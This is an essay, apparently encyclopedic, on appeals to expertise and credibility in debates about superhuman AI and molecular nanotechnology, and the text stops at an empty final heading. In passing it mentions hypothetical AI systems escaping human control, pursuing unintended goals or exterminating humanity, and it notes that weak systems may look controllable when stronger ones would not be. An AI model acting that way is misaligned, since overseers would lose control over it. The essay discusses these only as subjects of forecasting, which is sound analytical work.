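# Credibility and appeals to expertise in debates about technologies that do not yet exist

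## What an expert is and how expertise is invoked

An unbuilt technology is one that people have described and argued about but that has no working example. Superhuman AI and molecular nanotechnology, which would manufacture things molecule by molecule, are two cases. Nobody can settle an argument about such a technology by examining a working machine, so people who disagree spend much of their effort arguing about each other. They cite prizes, jobs, signatures and old predictions, and they dispute one another's standing, meaning how much weight a person's word deserves on a question before anyone has looked at the arguments.

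In 2017 New Zealand's Otago Daily Times reprinted an article about machines becoming far more intelligent than people, which began with the words "Artificial intelligence expert Max Tegmark". Winikoff (2017), a professor of information science at the University of Otago, objected that Tegmark "is a physicist". He wrote that he would not go to a dentist for health advice, and that an expert in one domain may have no expertise even in a related one. He cited instead a recent survey of machine-learning researchers, whom he did consider experts. Their pooled answers gave human-level machine intelligence a 50 per cent chance of arriving within 45 years, and they thought explosive progress after that was possible but improbable. Winikoff concluded that the experts generally do not believe in superintelligence.

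In the same piece, Winikoff conceded that nobody knows whether intelligence has an upper limit or whether superintelligence is possible. That concession is in tension with his conclusion. Machine-learning researchers know a great deal about the programs they build, and the newspaper's label probably did need correcting. But Winikoff assumed that their knowledge extends to a machine that may not be possible, when he needed to show that it does.

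### The two technologies

Superhuman AI, as most people in these debates use the term, means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it does only one thing. Many writers say "superintelligence" instead. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* uses that word for a self-improving AI that far surpasses the best human minds in virtually all domains. The journalist Jesse Singal, in *How To Navigate the Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, writes that the term has no precise definition, though "we seem to be approaching it".

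No such system exists as of autumn 2026, but related AI systems are impressive. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, describes the present as a period when AI systems are better than humans at many things and worse at others. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, said that autumn that he believed he had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis while working with the company's model Claude, but nobody had verified the claim when Common Dreams reported it. Even Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving", which implies that it is not here yet.

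Molecular nanotechnology is a proposal to manufacture products with molecular assemblers, machines that would position reactive molecules under programmed control. The engineer K. Eric Drexler developed the proposal in the 1980s. The molecular machinery that cells use to build proteins is not an assembler, and neither are the microscopes physicists have used to push single atoms across a surface or the fine particles and coatings sold as nanotechnology. Nobody has built an assembler, and the chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, told Drexler in a public exchange that it could not be done.

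### What makes someone an expert

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) ties expertise to truth. An expert in a domain has more true beliefs about it, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. Because most people may know almost nothing about the domain, the expert must also possess "a substantial body of truths" in it, a threshold Goldman admits is very vague. The expert also needs the skill to use these truths to answer new questions correctly. This skill matters most for an unbuilt technology, because the questions people want answered about it are all new.

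In *On a Razor's Edge* (2014), Douglas Walton, an argumentation theorist at the University of Windsor, objects to an earlier version of this definition. He thinks it implies that if one of two experts knows less than the other, that person is not an expert. The objection seems mistaken, because the wording he quotes requires an expert to know more than "almost anybody else", and several people can meet that condition at once.

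All this defines objective expertise, which means actually being an expert. Goldman calls someone a reputational expert if they are widely believed to be an expert, whether or not they are one. Reputation and expertise can differ for a whole field as well as for a single charlatan. Grundmann, in *Experts*, compares the astronomer Ptolemy with the phrenologist Franz Gall. Ptolemy was an expert for his time, although any high-school student now knows things about the sky that he did not. Gall was never an expert in reading personality from the skull, because nobody can competently judge personality from a skull's shape.

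Gall's case also shows why Goldman needs to distinguish primary from secondary questions. Primary questions are the ones that people who study a subject mainly want answered. Secondary questions are about the existing evidence and arguments on the primary questions, and what prominent researchers think of that evidence and those arguments. Whether an assembler could place carbon atoms reliably is a primary question. Which objections chemists have published and how Drexler replied are secondary questions. For superhuman AI, one primary question is whether such a system would pursue goals that its makers did not intend, and a person can answer secondary questions about this by reading.

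In the strong sense, an expert has unusually extensive true beliefs about both primary and secondary questions. Goldman also allows a weak sense, for someone who has mastered only the secondary questions. Two people who have read the same papers and run the same experiments may both be experts in the weak sense, even if they disagree about nearly everything important in superhuman AI. At most one of them is an expert in the strong sense, because at least one must be largely wrong, and an onlooker has no working system to check their claims against.

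Grundmann objects to the phrase "more true beliefs and/or fewer false ones" in the definition. If having fewer false beliefs is sufficient, a person who never commits to any belief counts as an expert. If it is necessary, a working researcher with thousands of beliefs, some of them mistaken, may not count as one, because laypeople who have never thought about the subject have fewer false beliefs about it. Grundmann also imagines Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but gets every answer he asks for from a friend who is a world-famous mathematician. Max has many true beliefs about mathematics but is still not a mathematician. A politician or journalist who repeats what a famous researcher told them about future AI is at best in Max's position, since Max's friend can prove what he says and the researcher cannot.

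To exclude Max, Grundmann prefers to define an expert as someone who has more evidence than most people, reasons from it better, and is sufficiently competent as a result. This definition looks more favorable to people who study unbuilt technologies, since outsiders can partly inspect their evidence and reasoning, but it still requires truth because Grundmann takes competence to mean forming many beliefs by a reliable process.

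### The argument from expert opinion

When someone cites an expert, they are usually making an argument with a standard form, which Walton first set out in 1989. With E for the expert, S for the subject and A for the claim, it runs:

- E is an expert in S.
- E asserts that A is true.
- A lies within S.
- Therefore A is plausible.

The argument is defeasible, meaning that it supports its conclusion until someone gives a reason to withdraw that support. Walton attaches six critical questions to it: how credible E is, whether A falls within E's field, what exactly E said, whether E is personally trustworthy, whether other experts agree, and what evidence E has. A bad answer undercuts the argument but does not show that A is false. For example, pointing out that Tegmark is a physicist removes one reason for believing him about superintelligence but does not affect his arguments. Winikoff himself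 acknowledged that a non-expert is not necessarily wrong.

If S is superhuman AI or molecular assemblers, the premise that E is an expert in S requires E to hold many true beliefs about a machine that nobody has observed. *Argument from Expert Opinion as Legal Evidence* (Godden and Walton 2006) breaks the six questions into smaller ones, including whether the field is "a genuine area of knowledge". American courts have struggled with the same question. They once inferred expertise from success in an occupation, and Godden and Walton quote the criticism that this test could not distinguish "astrophysics from astrology". In 1923 a court in Washington, ruling on an early lie detector, required the underlying principle to be generally accepted in its particular field, which moved the judgement from customers to colleagues. This test still assumed that the principle belonged to a sound field.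 A group of people who accept one another's methods for thinking about unbuilt machines could pass it without being right about any of them.

The obvious fix is to let S be a field that already exists. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, is clearly an expert in neural networks, and Smalley was one in chemistry. But then it becomes doubtful that A lies within S. The claim that superhuman AI would escape human control, for example, may belong partly to the science of neural networks and partly to economics, security or no established discipline. Godden and Walton address this too, asking how close E's field is to the one at issue and whether expert knowledge in any field bears directly on the matter. Someone defending an appeal to expertise about an unbuilt technology can usually strengthen one of the two premises by weakening the other, since defining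 S more broadly makes A more likely to fall within it but E less likely to be an expert in all of it.

E's assertion is easier to check, but in Walton's original wording E asserts that A is "known to be true", and very few people in the AI dispute say anything so strong. Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, puts it above 10 per cent for the next decade. These estimates express uncertainty, and a listener who turns them into "experts say AI will kill us" or "experts admit it probably won't" has changed the premise.

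Godden and Walton hold that a critic who asks one of these questions doesn't need evidence for it, and that the person relying on the expert has to answer. Walton later adopted a more careful rule: some questions defeat the argument unless they are answered, while others count only if the critic supports them with evidence. The later rule seems better for these disputes. Someone who cites an expert on superhuman AI should be able to say what the expertise consists in, but a critic who calls the expert dishonest should offer some evidence of dishonesty.

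### Choosing between two experts

Most people who follow these arguments can judge few of the technical points for themselves. Goldman's main concern is with them, and with what he calls the novice/two-expert problem: whether a layperson can justifiably trust one of two disagreeing experts over the other while remaining a layperson. Plato raised a version of it in the *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. The philosopher John Hardwig held that a layperson's reliance on an expert is bound to be blind. Goldman is more hopeful. A juror who saw nothing of a crime can still learn whether a witness was present and how good the witness's eyesight is, and Goldman looks for evidence of the same sort about experts. He lists five kinds:

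- Arguments: the case each expert makes for their own view and against the rival's.
- Agreement: how many other putative experts take each side.
- Appraisals: what people who assess experts think of each, including the degrees and posts they have conferred.
- Interests: whether money, career or a bias common to the whole field might bend the expert's judgement.
- Track records: how often each expert's past answers in the domain turned out right.

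Goldman thinks that experts' track records may be a layperson's best evidence about whom to trust, because anyone can check some predictions, such as the date of an eclipse, when the day comes. The comparison between a layperson judging experts and a juror judging eyewitnesses fits poorly when a technology has not been built, because no one has observed it.

Specialists are not much better off when they judge each other. An expert in an ordinary field can test a colleague's opinions against their own, which the philosopher Philip Kitcher calls direct calibration. This works tolerably where experiments have already corrected many of the expert's own opinions. But researchers who fear superhuman AI and those who believe it is a fantasy will mark each other down, because each side judges credibility by the conclusion in dispute.

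### The appeals people make

People in these debates appeal to expertise in six ways. They cite their own credentials, cite someone else's authority, speak as industry insiders, point out how many experts share their view, refer to forecasting records, and deny that an opponent has standing to speak on the subject.

Few people announce their own credentials, because whoever introduces them generally does it. The University of Otago presented Winikoff as one of two "experts", and he wrote in turn about what "AI experts know". A subtler way to invoke expertise is to claim the question for one's own discipline. In a passage in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), Pinker, a cognitive psychologist, complained that talk of an existential threat from AI is "unmoored from" evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology, "real AI", sociology and the history of technology.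 These fields may bear on the matter, and if they do, Pinker gains standing as an expert in one of them.

A writer can borrow authority by naming a recognized expert. *Will AI kill everyone?*, by jai, explains that the Turing Award is the highest distinction in computer science and that Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun won it in 2018, before reporting what Hinton and Bengio fear. Senator Bernie Sanders has cited Hinton in much the same way. In Goldman's terms the prize is an appraisal, and the committee was appraising work on neural networks that already ran. LeCun, who shared the prize, rejects the warnings.

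Insiders draw their credibility from their position, which supposedly lets them see more. The blogger Zvi writes in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, "Those who know keep warning us about AI risks." The best-known case is Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Philip Ball, in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, was dismayed that so few commentators questioned the assumption that the makers of a technology "surely" know best. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, thinks Coxon can testify to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic commonly think, having worked there for about three years, but that some of his other claims are "out of his expertise" (*No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*,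 2026). In Goldman's vocabulary, Coxon is a good source on a secondary question, but his job does not by itself make him one on the primary question of what superhuman AI would do.

Some appeals to expertise count experts, through petitions or surveys. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. One stated purpose was to publicise "the growing number of experts and public figures" who take the risk seriously. The Center printed signatories' titles beside their names, so readers saw both numbers and credentials. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) relies on a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties. Over half of them saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of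 human power. Nine years earlier, Winikoff had used a survey of researchers to argue that the experts were not worried. He and Alexander drew on answers to different questions, so a claim that experts agree is of little use unless it specifies what they agree on.

Both sides use forecasting records to challenge each other's credibility. Alexander cites Pinker's doubts from 2019, 2022 and 2023 that language models would keep getting more capable, each of which newer models soon contradicted. He asks how this record fits with "your status as one of America's top public intellectuals", implying that Pinker's expertise on AI is only reputational. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) responds by challenging a forecast Alexander worked on. He quotes *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander co-wrote, in one ending of which an AI exterminates humanity in 2030. Pinker observes that the year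 it gave as most likely was by then about six weeks away, though he adds that the median estimates were "somewhat longer".

People deny an opponent's standing on different grounds, which need different answers. Winikoff complained that Tegmark came from the wrong field. Coxon's detractors called him an entry-level employee, which Marcus thought absurd for someone with more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI. The technology critic Paris Marx, in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, doubts that the industry can be trusted to describe where its technology is heading. He objects to the industry's vested interest, so he could accept everything the engineers know about their systems and still discount what their companies say in public. The linguist Emily Bender, whom Ball quotes, criticizes the news media. She laments "how expertise is being constructed" in coverage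 of AI, where interviewers are credulous towards people from the industry and, as Ball puts it, leave the critics to the "sceptics box".

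## Why no one can demonstrate expertise in superhuman AI

At present nobody can show that they are an expert on superhuman AI, however talented they are, because the thing they would have to be right about does not exist. This reasoning, the argument from non-existence, has four premises:

1. To demonstrate expertise in a subject, a person has to answer some of its primary questions in a way that other people can check.
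2. The primary questions about superhuman AI concern how such a system would behave, and no such system exists to check the answers against.
3. Success with existing systems demonstrates expertise in superhuman AI only if it transfers, meaning that whatever made the person right about existing systems would also make them right about superhuman ones.
4. Whether it transfers is itself in dispute.

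The conclusion is that nobody can now demonstrate expertise in superhuman AI.

The fourth premise is too weak. Many people dispute evolution, but biologists can still demonstrate their expertise to anyone who will look at the evidence. The conclusion follows only if the available evidence does not settle the dispute, even for a fair-minded person who knows that evidence well. The word "now" also matters, because a working superhuman system would let people check earlier claims about it.

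### Answers that other people can check

Goldman supports something like the first premise with an example from astronomy, the statement that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. In 2000 an ordinary person could only guess whether this was true, so Goldman calls it esoteric for people living then. On the day itself anyone in Santa Fe will be able to go outside and look, and the statement will have become exoteric, or open to people without training. If someone keeps making such statements while they are esoteric and keeps turning out to be right, a layperson can infer that this person has some way of knowing that others lack, even without learning what it is.

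Lucky guesses could undermine the inference, but Goldman points out that many expert questions are hard to answer correctly by luck. A doctor who picks the right drug from tens of thousands has probably not guessed. The engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the moon had to find a series of steps that would work among indefinitely many that would not.

The most famous question about superhuman AI, whether it would wipe out humanity, is a poor test of expertise by these standards. It has two possible answers and can be tested at most once, so a correct answer would show little about the person who gave it. The answer "yes" also cannot become exoteric, because nobody would be left to check it, although people could see that a prediction of extinction by a certain year had failed.

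Most experts never prove themselves to the public in this way. A newly qualified astronomer, for example, may not have made any successful predictions. Goldman thinks that if people with a verified record train others, the trainees plausibly have comparable knowledge, and that the verified experts can also vouch for people they did not train. This is how a credential can be good evidence of expertise. But it has to trace back to someone whose answers turned out to be right, and no one has such a record on superhuman AI.

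Psychologists who study professional judgement have arrived at a similar requirement. Daniel Kahneman, whose research showed that intuitive judgements are often flawed, and Gary Klein, who studied firefighters and others whose intuitions are good, set out to write about their disagreements and found that they mostly agreed. Their paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) gives two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues about what will happen, and the person must have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice and "feedback that is both rapid and unequivocal".

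Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not say how. Infections have early signs, and a nurse sees many infants and soon learns which were ill. Stock pickers have no such reliable signs to learn from, because a share's price would already reflect any public information that reliably predicted it.

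Shanteau argued in *Competence in experts* (1992) that researchers disagreed about how good experts are because they had studied different kinds of task. According to Kahneman and Klein, he found that astronomers, test pilots, chess masters and livestock judges perform well, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts perform poorly. Physicians, nurses and auditors appear on both lists. An auditor may be skilled with accounts receivable but much less skilled at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the rule.

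People who build AI systems probably have fractionated expertise too. An engineer who changes how a language model is trained can test the new version, often within days, but has never tested a superhuman system. Kahneman and Klein describe what tends to happen to people in this position, such as finance professionals, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts. Ample feedback on short-term judgements makes them confident. Feedback on their long-term judgements is too late, sparse and ambiguous to correct that confidence when they extend it to questions where they have no skill.

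Researchers also cannot tell from their own confidence whether they have real expertise. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt strongly that he knew how each would turn out. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless, but the feeling did not fade. An AI researcher's certainty is therefore weak evidence, whether the researcher expects disaster or finds the idea ridiculous.

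Being very intelligent does not make someone an expert in superhuman AI. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, distinguish expertise from reasoning ability, since expertise comes from experience and training, and experience teaches accurately only when the task is predictable. People interested in superhuman AI have sometimes confused the two. One example is how people talked about Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is now among the best-known people predicting that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In his essay *Superintelligence* (2015), the AI developer Ben Goertzel recalls that in the early years of the institute Yudkowsky led in founding, he often heard that Yudkowsky might be the only person alive smart enough to work out how to make such a system friendly. Even if that was true, Yudkowsky had not demonstrated expertise in superhuman AI.

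In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) applied research on expert judgement to predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They concluded that the task is not suited to good expert performance. They also examined 95 such predictions and reported that experts' dates were indistinguishable from non-experts'. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this second result to a mistake in building and interpreting a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The mistake does not affect their theoretical reason for expecting poor predictions, which is compatible with experts doing somewhat better than laypeople and still doing badly.

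All this research concerns intuition, the judgement that comes to mind without explicit reasoning. It is a reason to doubt people who say that years of working with AI have given them a feel for where it is going, but not people who can derive an answer from a sound theory and show their reasoning.

### Whether a theory could replace the machine

Astronomers can demonstrate expertise about the eclipse of 2130, even though it hasn't happened yet. Their theory of how the earth and moon move gave the right dates for past eclipses that people observed, and the next century's eclipses involve the same bodies and forces. Similarly, the engineers who planned the first moon landing were applying mechanics that others had tested for centuries. Drexler has made a similar claim about molecular assemblers, calling the approach exploratory engineering.

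So the second premise is not enough by itself. The argument also requires that no theory of AI has passed comparable tests, and several candidates are worth examining.

Bostrom, whose book Brundage (2015) reviewed favourably in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, models the rate at which a system's intelligence (I) grows as optimization power (O), the effort that goes into improving the system, divided by recalcitrance (R), the difficulty of improving it, or dI/dt = O/R. If the system begins to do its own AI research, O may rise in proportion to I. In that case, intelligence grows exponentially if R stays constant, but it grows at a constant rate if R also rises in proportion to I, and ever more slowly if R rises with the square of I.

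The formula helps show what the disagreement is about, but it fits an explosion and a slowdown equally well until someone measures R. Astronomers can observe the positions and motions they use in a calculation, but nobody has an agreed unit for recalcitrance, or even for intelligence. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Brundage quotes, argues that there is no single thing to measure, because "intelligence" is only a name for being better at many mental tasks.

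In the same review, Yoshua Bengio, who has since become prominent among those who fear superhuman AI, suggested that rapidly growing complexity might one day stall AI research. He thought this could explain why whales and elephants, which have bigger brains than ours, are not superintelligent. He said people did not know enough to make "anything but informed guesses" about this. Brundage himself wrote that settling the question would take a rigorous account of what intelligence is and how far it can be improved, and that the field had no robust consensus on these matters. AI systems have improved enormously since 2015, but Hinton and LeCun still disagree about what they will lead to.

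Mathematical work on idealized agents is another possible way to demonstrate expertise. By 2015 Yudkowsky's institute had hired mathematicians who were proving theorems inspired by his ideas. Goertzel found the theorems interesting but thought that none of them yet had any particular practical implications. He also objected that Bostrom and Yudkowsky picture an intelligent system as a reward maximizer, then present the dangers of reward maximizers as dangers of AI in general. Proving a theorem does not show whether a future machine will satisfy its assumptions.

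Trends are a third possibility. Armstrong and Sotala call Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, a highly successful model even though it does not include the causes of the doubling. Researchers have since found regularities called scaling laws, which relate how well a language model predicts text to the computing power and data used to train it. Engineers can use them to estimate a larger model's error on text before they build it. These estimates are real predictions about machines that do not exist, and they are the closest the field comes to astronomy. But predicting from that error whether a system will obey its operators requires further assumptions that nobody has tested in the same way.

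None of these is as well established as the theory behind eclipse tables, so the second premise holds until someone produces a theory that is.

### What existing systems can show

Some AI systems are already superhuman at narrow tasks. A chess rating depends on wins and losses against other rated players, so a person who barely knows the rules can verify that a program is stronger than the world champion. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, four games to one. Its builders showed that they were experts in making a machine play Go, without having to play better than Lee themselves.

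People can easily check the work of a machine that plays a game better than they do, so the second premise cannot rest on the claim that such checks are always impossible. The rules determine who has won, the game ends within hours, and players can repeat it thousands of times. Kahneman and Klein count chess among the few activities in which a master will not meet a genuinely new challenge. Superhuman AI would also do work like advising a government, where no rule determines whether the advice was good and nobody can repeat the situation to test different advice. A Go program also has no opportunity to escape anyone's control, so its builders' success is poor evidence that they could correctly predict whether a more general system would try to escape.

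The general-purpose systems of 2026 make it possible to test a wider range of claims. Mathematics is a good example because checking a proof can be much easier than finding it. If other mathematicians confirm Alpöge's claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, people who said that such systems could contribute nothing to deep mathematics will have been wrong. If they find a gap, the proof will fail, and no one will need to settle what intelligence is to establish that. Newer language models have already provided a similar test of Pinker's doubts about whether earlier ones would keep improving.

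People can also check claims about how well AI programs. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, an essay prompted by an interview with Yudkowsky, the computer scientist Cal Newport wrote that the best coding models of the time seemed to struggle with anything more advanced than basic demonstrations. Any programmer could test that claim then, and can test it again with each new model. His larger claim, that we have no idea how to make AI systems capable of building cutting-edge AI on their own, is harder to test, but people can still compare it with what they observe.

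Most such feedback takes the form of benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that someone can mark. Whoever writes a benchmark has to know the answers or be able to recognize them, so benchmarks cover work that people can already judge. A high score is evidence about those tasks and perhaps similar ones. A system could get every question right and still fall far short of doing nearly all cognitive work better than people do, and no one could tell from the score what goals it would pursue if it could do that work.

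Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, but he did not wash his hands, so he gave patients the disease and his predictions looked superb. Tests of today's AI could also mislead, because a system too weak to escape its operators will appear controllable whether or not a much stronger system would be.

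One reply to the third and fourth premises is that expertise transfers by degrees. A person who correctly predicted what each new generation of models would do, including how it would misbehave, would deserve some trust about the next generation, since it would differ only modestly from the last. If AI progressed in small enough steps, that person's authority could grow along with it, and they might never have to make predictions about a system very different from those they had already predicted correctly.

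The reply is a good one, so the conclusion is not that evidence of expertise is impossible. But the reply works only if the properties people fear or hope for appear gradually. Some people think that a system able to improve itself would pass through the intermediate stages very fast, or would behave differently once nobody could stop it. Others think this is fantasy. The disagreement about transfer is therefore the original disagreement again. According to the Psychology of Technology Institute's *Forecasting (with) AI*, some AI experts doubt that superhuman intelligence is even possible, while others expect it within decades. In the same report, the AI researcher Andrew Critch warns that expertise in nuclear engineering or AI should not pass for expertise in reasoning about human extinction.

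### Being right without being able to show it

Someone could have this expertise without being able to demonstrate it, and even if nobody has it, some opinions could still be better than others. People easily overlook both possibilities. An episode in nuclear physics illustrates the first.

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the most eminent nuclear physicist of his day, told the annual meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who claimed we could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was talking moonshine (Badash, 1986). He had reason to say this, because according to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, he had calculated that accelerating protons to split atoms would take substantially more energy than the splitting released. The Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) gave readers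 a stronger version, which left out the qualification about present means and reported that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine.

Leo Szilard, a far less prominent physicist, took the dismissal as a personal challenge, according to Wattenberg's *The Birth of the Nuclear Age* (1993). That same month, while crossing a street in London, he thought of a way around Rutherford's difficulty. James Chadwick had announced the discovery of the neutron the year before. If a nucleus struck by one neutron gave off two, those two could strike further nuclei, and the reaction would sustain itself without an accelerator.

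Szilard had no material that would do this. An acquaintance interviewed by Web of Stories recalled that Szilard first settled on beryllium, because physicists did not yet know atomic weights accurately and he thought its last neutron was barely held in place. His experiment failed. He had no substance that might work until he heard about the fission of uranium. Nine years after Rutherford's speech, Enrico Fermi had a self-sustaining uranium pile running under a grandstand in Chicago.

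In 1933, Szilard was right about an important primary question but had no way to prove it. A sensible layperson would have trusted Rutherford over him, and Szilard's failure with beryllium would have strengthened that trust. Rutherford's literal statement was also correct, since the means available in 1933 were inadequate. It might be too generous to call Szilard an expert in chain reactions at that point, because he had one excellent idea and a false belief about where to apply it. But someone today could have many true and well-founded beliefs about superhuman AI and be just as unable to show that they are true and well-founded.

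Those who predict catastrophe like this story. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Yudkowsky co-wrote, adds a later episode in which the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Fermi about chain reactions. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" When Rabi pressed him, Fermi explained that he meant a remote possibility, of about 10 per cent, and Rabi protested that 10 per cent is not remote. The protest was reasonable, and Rabi did not need to know more physics than Fermi to make it. But the story gives very little support to any particular forecaster. People retell it because Szilard turned out to be right, and they do not retell the stories of inventors whose equally vivid ideas came to nothing. Before the uranium experiments, a bystander could not have told Szilard from those inventors by their standing.

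Even if no one can demonstrate expertise in superhuman AI, some opinions about it are worse than others. Some contradict themselves or depend on false claims about existing systems, and anyone can mark them down for that. Goldman thinks even a listener who cannot follow the evidence may notice that one speaker answers every point the other makes, while the other answers none. He considers this a reasonable, though inconclusive, sign of greater expertise, and warns that a skilled debater can partly fake it by being quick and fluent.

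Some methods are also better than others, even where nobody judges well. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared clinicians' judgements with those of mechanical rules. The rules did clearly better in 63 studies and the clinicians in 8. Although the rules were often wrong, they were consistent, unlike the clinicians. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, likewise conclude from a set of case studies that models are superior to expert judgement and that everyone should be less certain. Nobody can simply build such a rule for superhuman AI, because it would need a collection of similar past cases. Still, a forecaster who states their assumptions and applies them consistently has an advantage over one who relies on intuition.

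### The same standard for every side

Critics usually aim the argument from non-existence at people who predict catastrophe. Newport complains that in the interview Yudkowsky went straight to why superhuman AI would be bad without explaining how anyone would build it. He compares this to a speaker at a bioethics conference who lectures on fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus without first showing that anyone can clone one. It is fair to ask for that explanation, and nothing Yudkowsky has done shows that he is an expert in how superhuman AI would behave.

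Newport has not demonstrated expertise in superhuman AI either. He writes that people with engineering experience can make reasonable predictions about the near future of AI, which is plausible, but the judgement that superhuman AI is too distant to be worth discussing goes beyond the near future. A safety researcher replying under the essay asked whether Newport was really confident that it was more than twenty years away, and suggested that even odds would be more sensible. The researcher added that if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning a Tyrannosaurus, people should certainly give talks about fences. This seems right about planning, but the even odds are also an estimate from someone who cannot demonstrate expertise in superhuman AI.

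People who promise enormous benefits have no better claim to expertise. Bostrom himself included an end to poverty and disease among the possible outcomes. Goertzel wants to build human-level machines and thinks that Bostrom and Yudkowsky exaggerate the danger. He wrote that nobody could know much about what the first such systems would be like, and concluded that nobody could say "anything especially confident" about their risks. If he is right, the same applies to their benefits.

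Those who call superhuman AI impossible could in principle prove their case without waiting for a machine to be built. Physicists rule out perpetual motion by appealing to the conservation of energy, and a proof that no machine could surpass human thought could likewise be checked today. Armstrong and Sotala examine two attempts, including one by the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who argued in 1961 that for any machine there is a mathematical sentence, named after Kurt Gödel, that the machine cannot recognize as true, though a human can. They reply that Lucas treats a real program as an idealized reasoner that knows everything its logic implies, and that nobody has written down the equivalent sentence for humans to test whether we would do any better.

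The other attempt uses a mathematical result to argue that no intelligence can do better than average in every possible circumstance. Even granting this, a program could still beat every human in every situation a human would ever encounter. So the people who say "impossible" have a way to demonstrate their claim that the others lack, but neither of these attempts succeeds.

The lack of experts in superhuman AI is not a good reason to ignore warnings about it. A person who thinks it is safe to ignore them must believe that the danger is small or far away, and that belief has no more expert backing than the warnings do. For the same reason, the lack of experts does not show that AI development must stop. When people cannot tell how large a risk is, what they should do depends on how bad each possible mistake would be, and expertise in AI does not settle that.

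### Weak expertise

People today can demonstrate expertise in Goldman's weak sense, which is mastery of the secondary questions, those about the existing evidence and arguments. Others can check whether someone has these right even though superhuman AI does not exist yet. An expert of this kind can restate an opponent's case in terms the opponent accepts, and can usually identify which assumption two opposed researchers would have to settle before they could agree.

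Grace's correction shows what such people contribute. She found the spreadsheet error without needing to know when human-level AI would arrive. The people who had made it could look at her evidence and agree, and everyone who had been quoting the result had a reason to stop. Goertzel was also answering a secondary question when he traced nearly all of the core ideas in Bostrom's book to Yudkowsky's writings. Anyone can check his claim by comparing the texts, and the answer matters to readers who might otherwise count Bostrom and Yudkowsky as independent sources.

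Weak expertise is easy to overrate, because a person who has read everything on a subject can sound as if they know the answers. In Gall's day, a scholar could have mastered everything published for and against phrenology. The literature on superhuman AI may be much better, but a scholar's mastery of it would look the same if it were not. That mastery gives a listener no reason to accept the scholar's own view of what such a machine would do, beyond the arguments for that view.

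## Credentials from fields that already exist

Most credentials in debates about unbuilt technologies are genuine but were earned in other subjects, as Hinton's and Smalley's Nobel Prizes were. People with such credentials have adjacent expertise, meaning demonstrated expertise in an existing field that bears on an unbuilt technology without covering it. Their expertise should add to their standing to a degree that depends on what their credentials showed.

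### What a credential certifies

According to Goldman, the established authorities in a field certify trainees once they are satisfied that the trainees have mastered the methods they consider fundamental and have "knowledge of (or belief in)" the propositions they consider basic facts or laws. Goldman therefore treats a credential as a form of agreement between experts. A layperson can learn from a doctorate in chemistry that some chemists found the holder's methods and beliefs to be much like their own. This is valuable because chemists are right about so much of chemistry. But the words "or belief in" matter because examiners can make sure that a student shares their beliefs, and a student who shares mistaken ones gets the same certificate.

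An authority that certified people on superhuman AI would need tested methods for working out how such a system behaves, and some agreed facts about it. Computer science departments have both for programs that exist. An organisation that trains AI safety researchers can check that they have read the literature and can run a sound experiment on a current model, and a certificate to that effect would be worth having. But the organisation could check a trainee's beliefs about superhuman AI only against those of its own staff.

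Universities sometimes award degrees for work on unbuilt technologies. MIT gave Drexler a doctorate in 1991 for a thesis on molecular machinery. His examiners could check his physics and calculations, so the degree is some evidence that these were competent. It is much weaker evidence that anyone could build what he described, because neither he nor his examiners had any experience with a working assembler.

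### Trespassing where nobody is established

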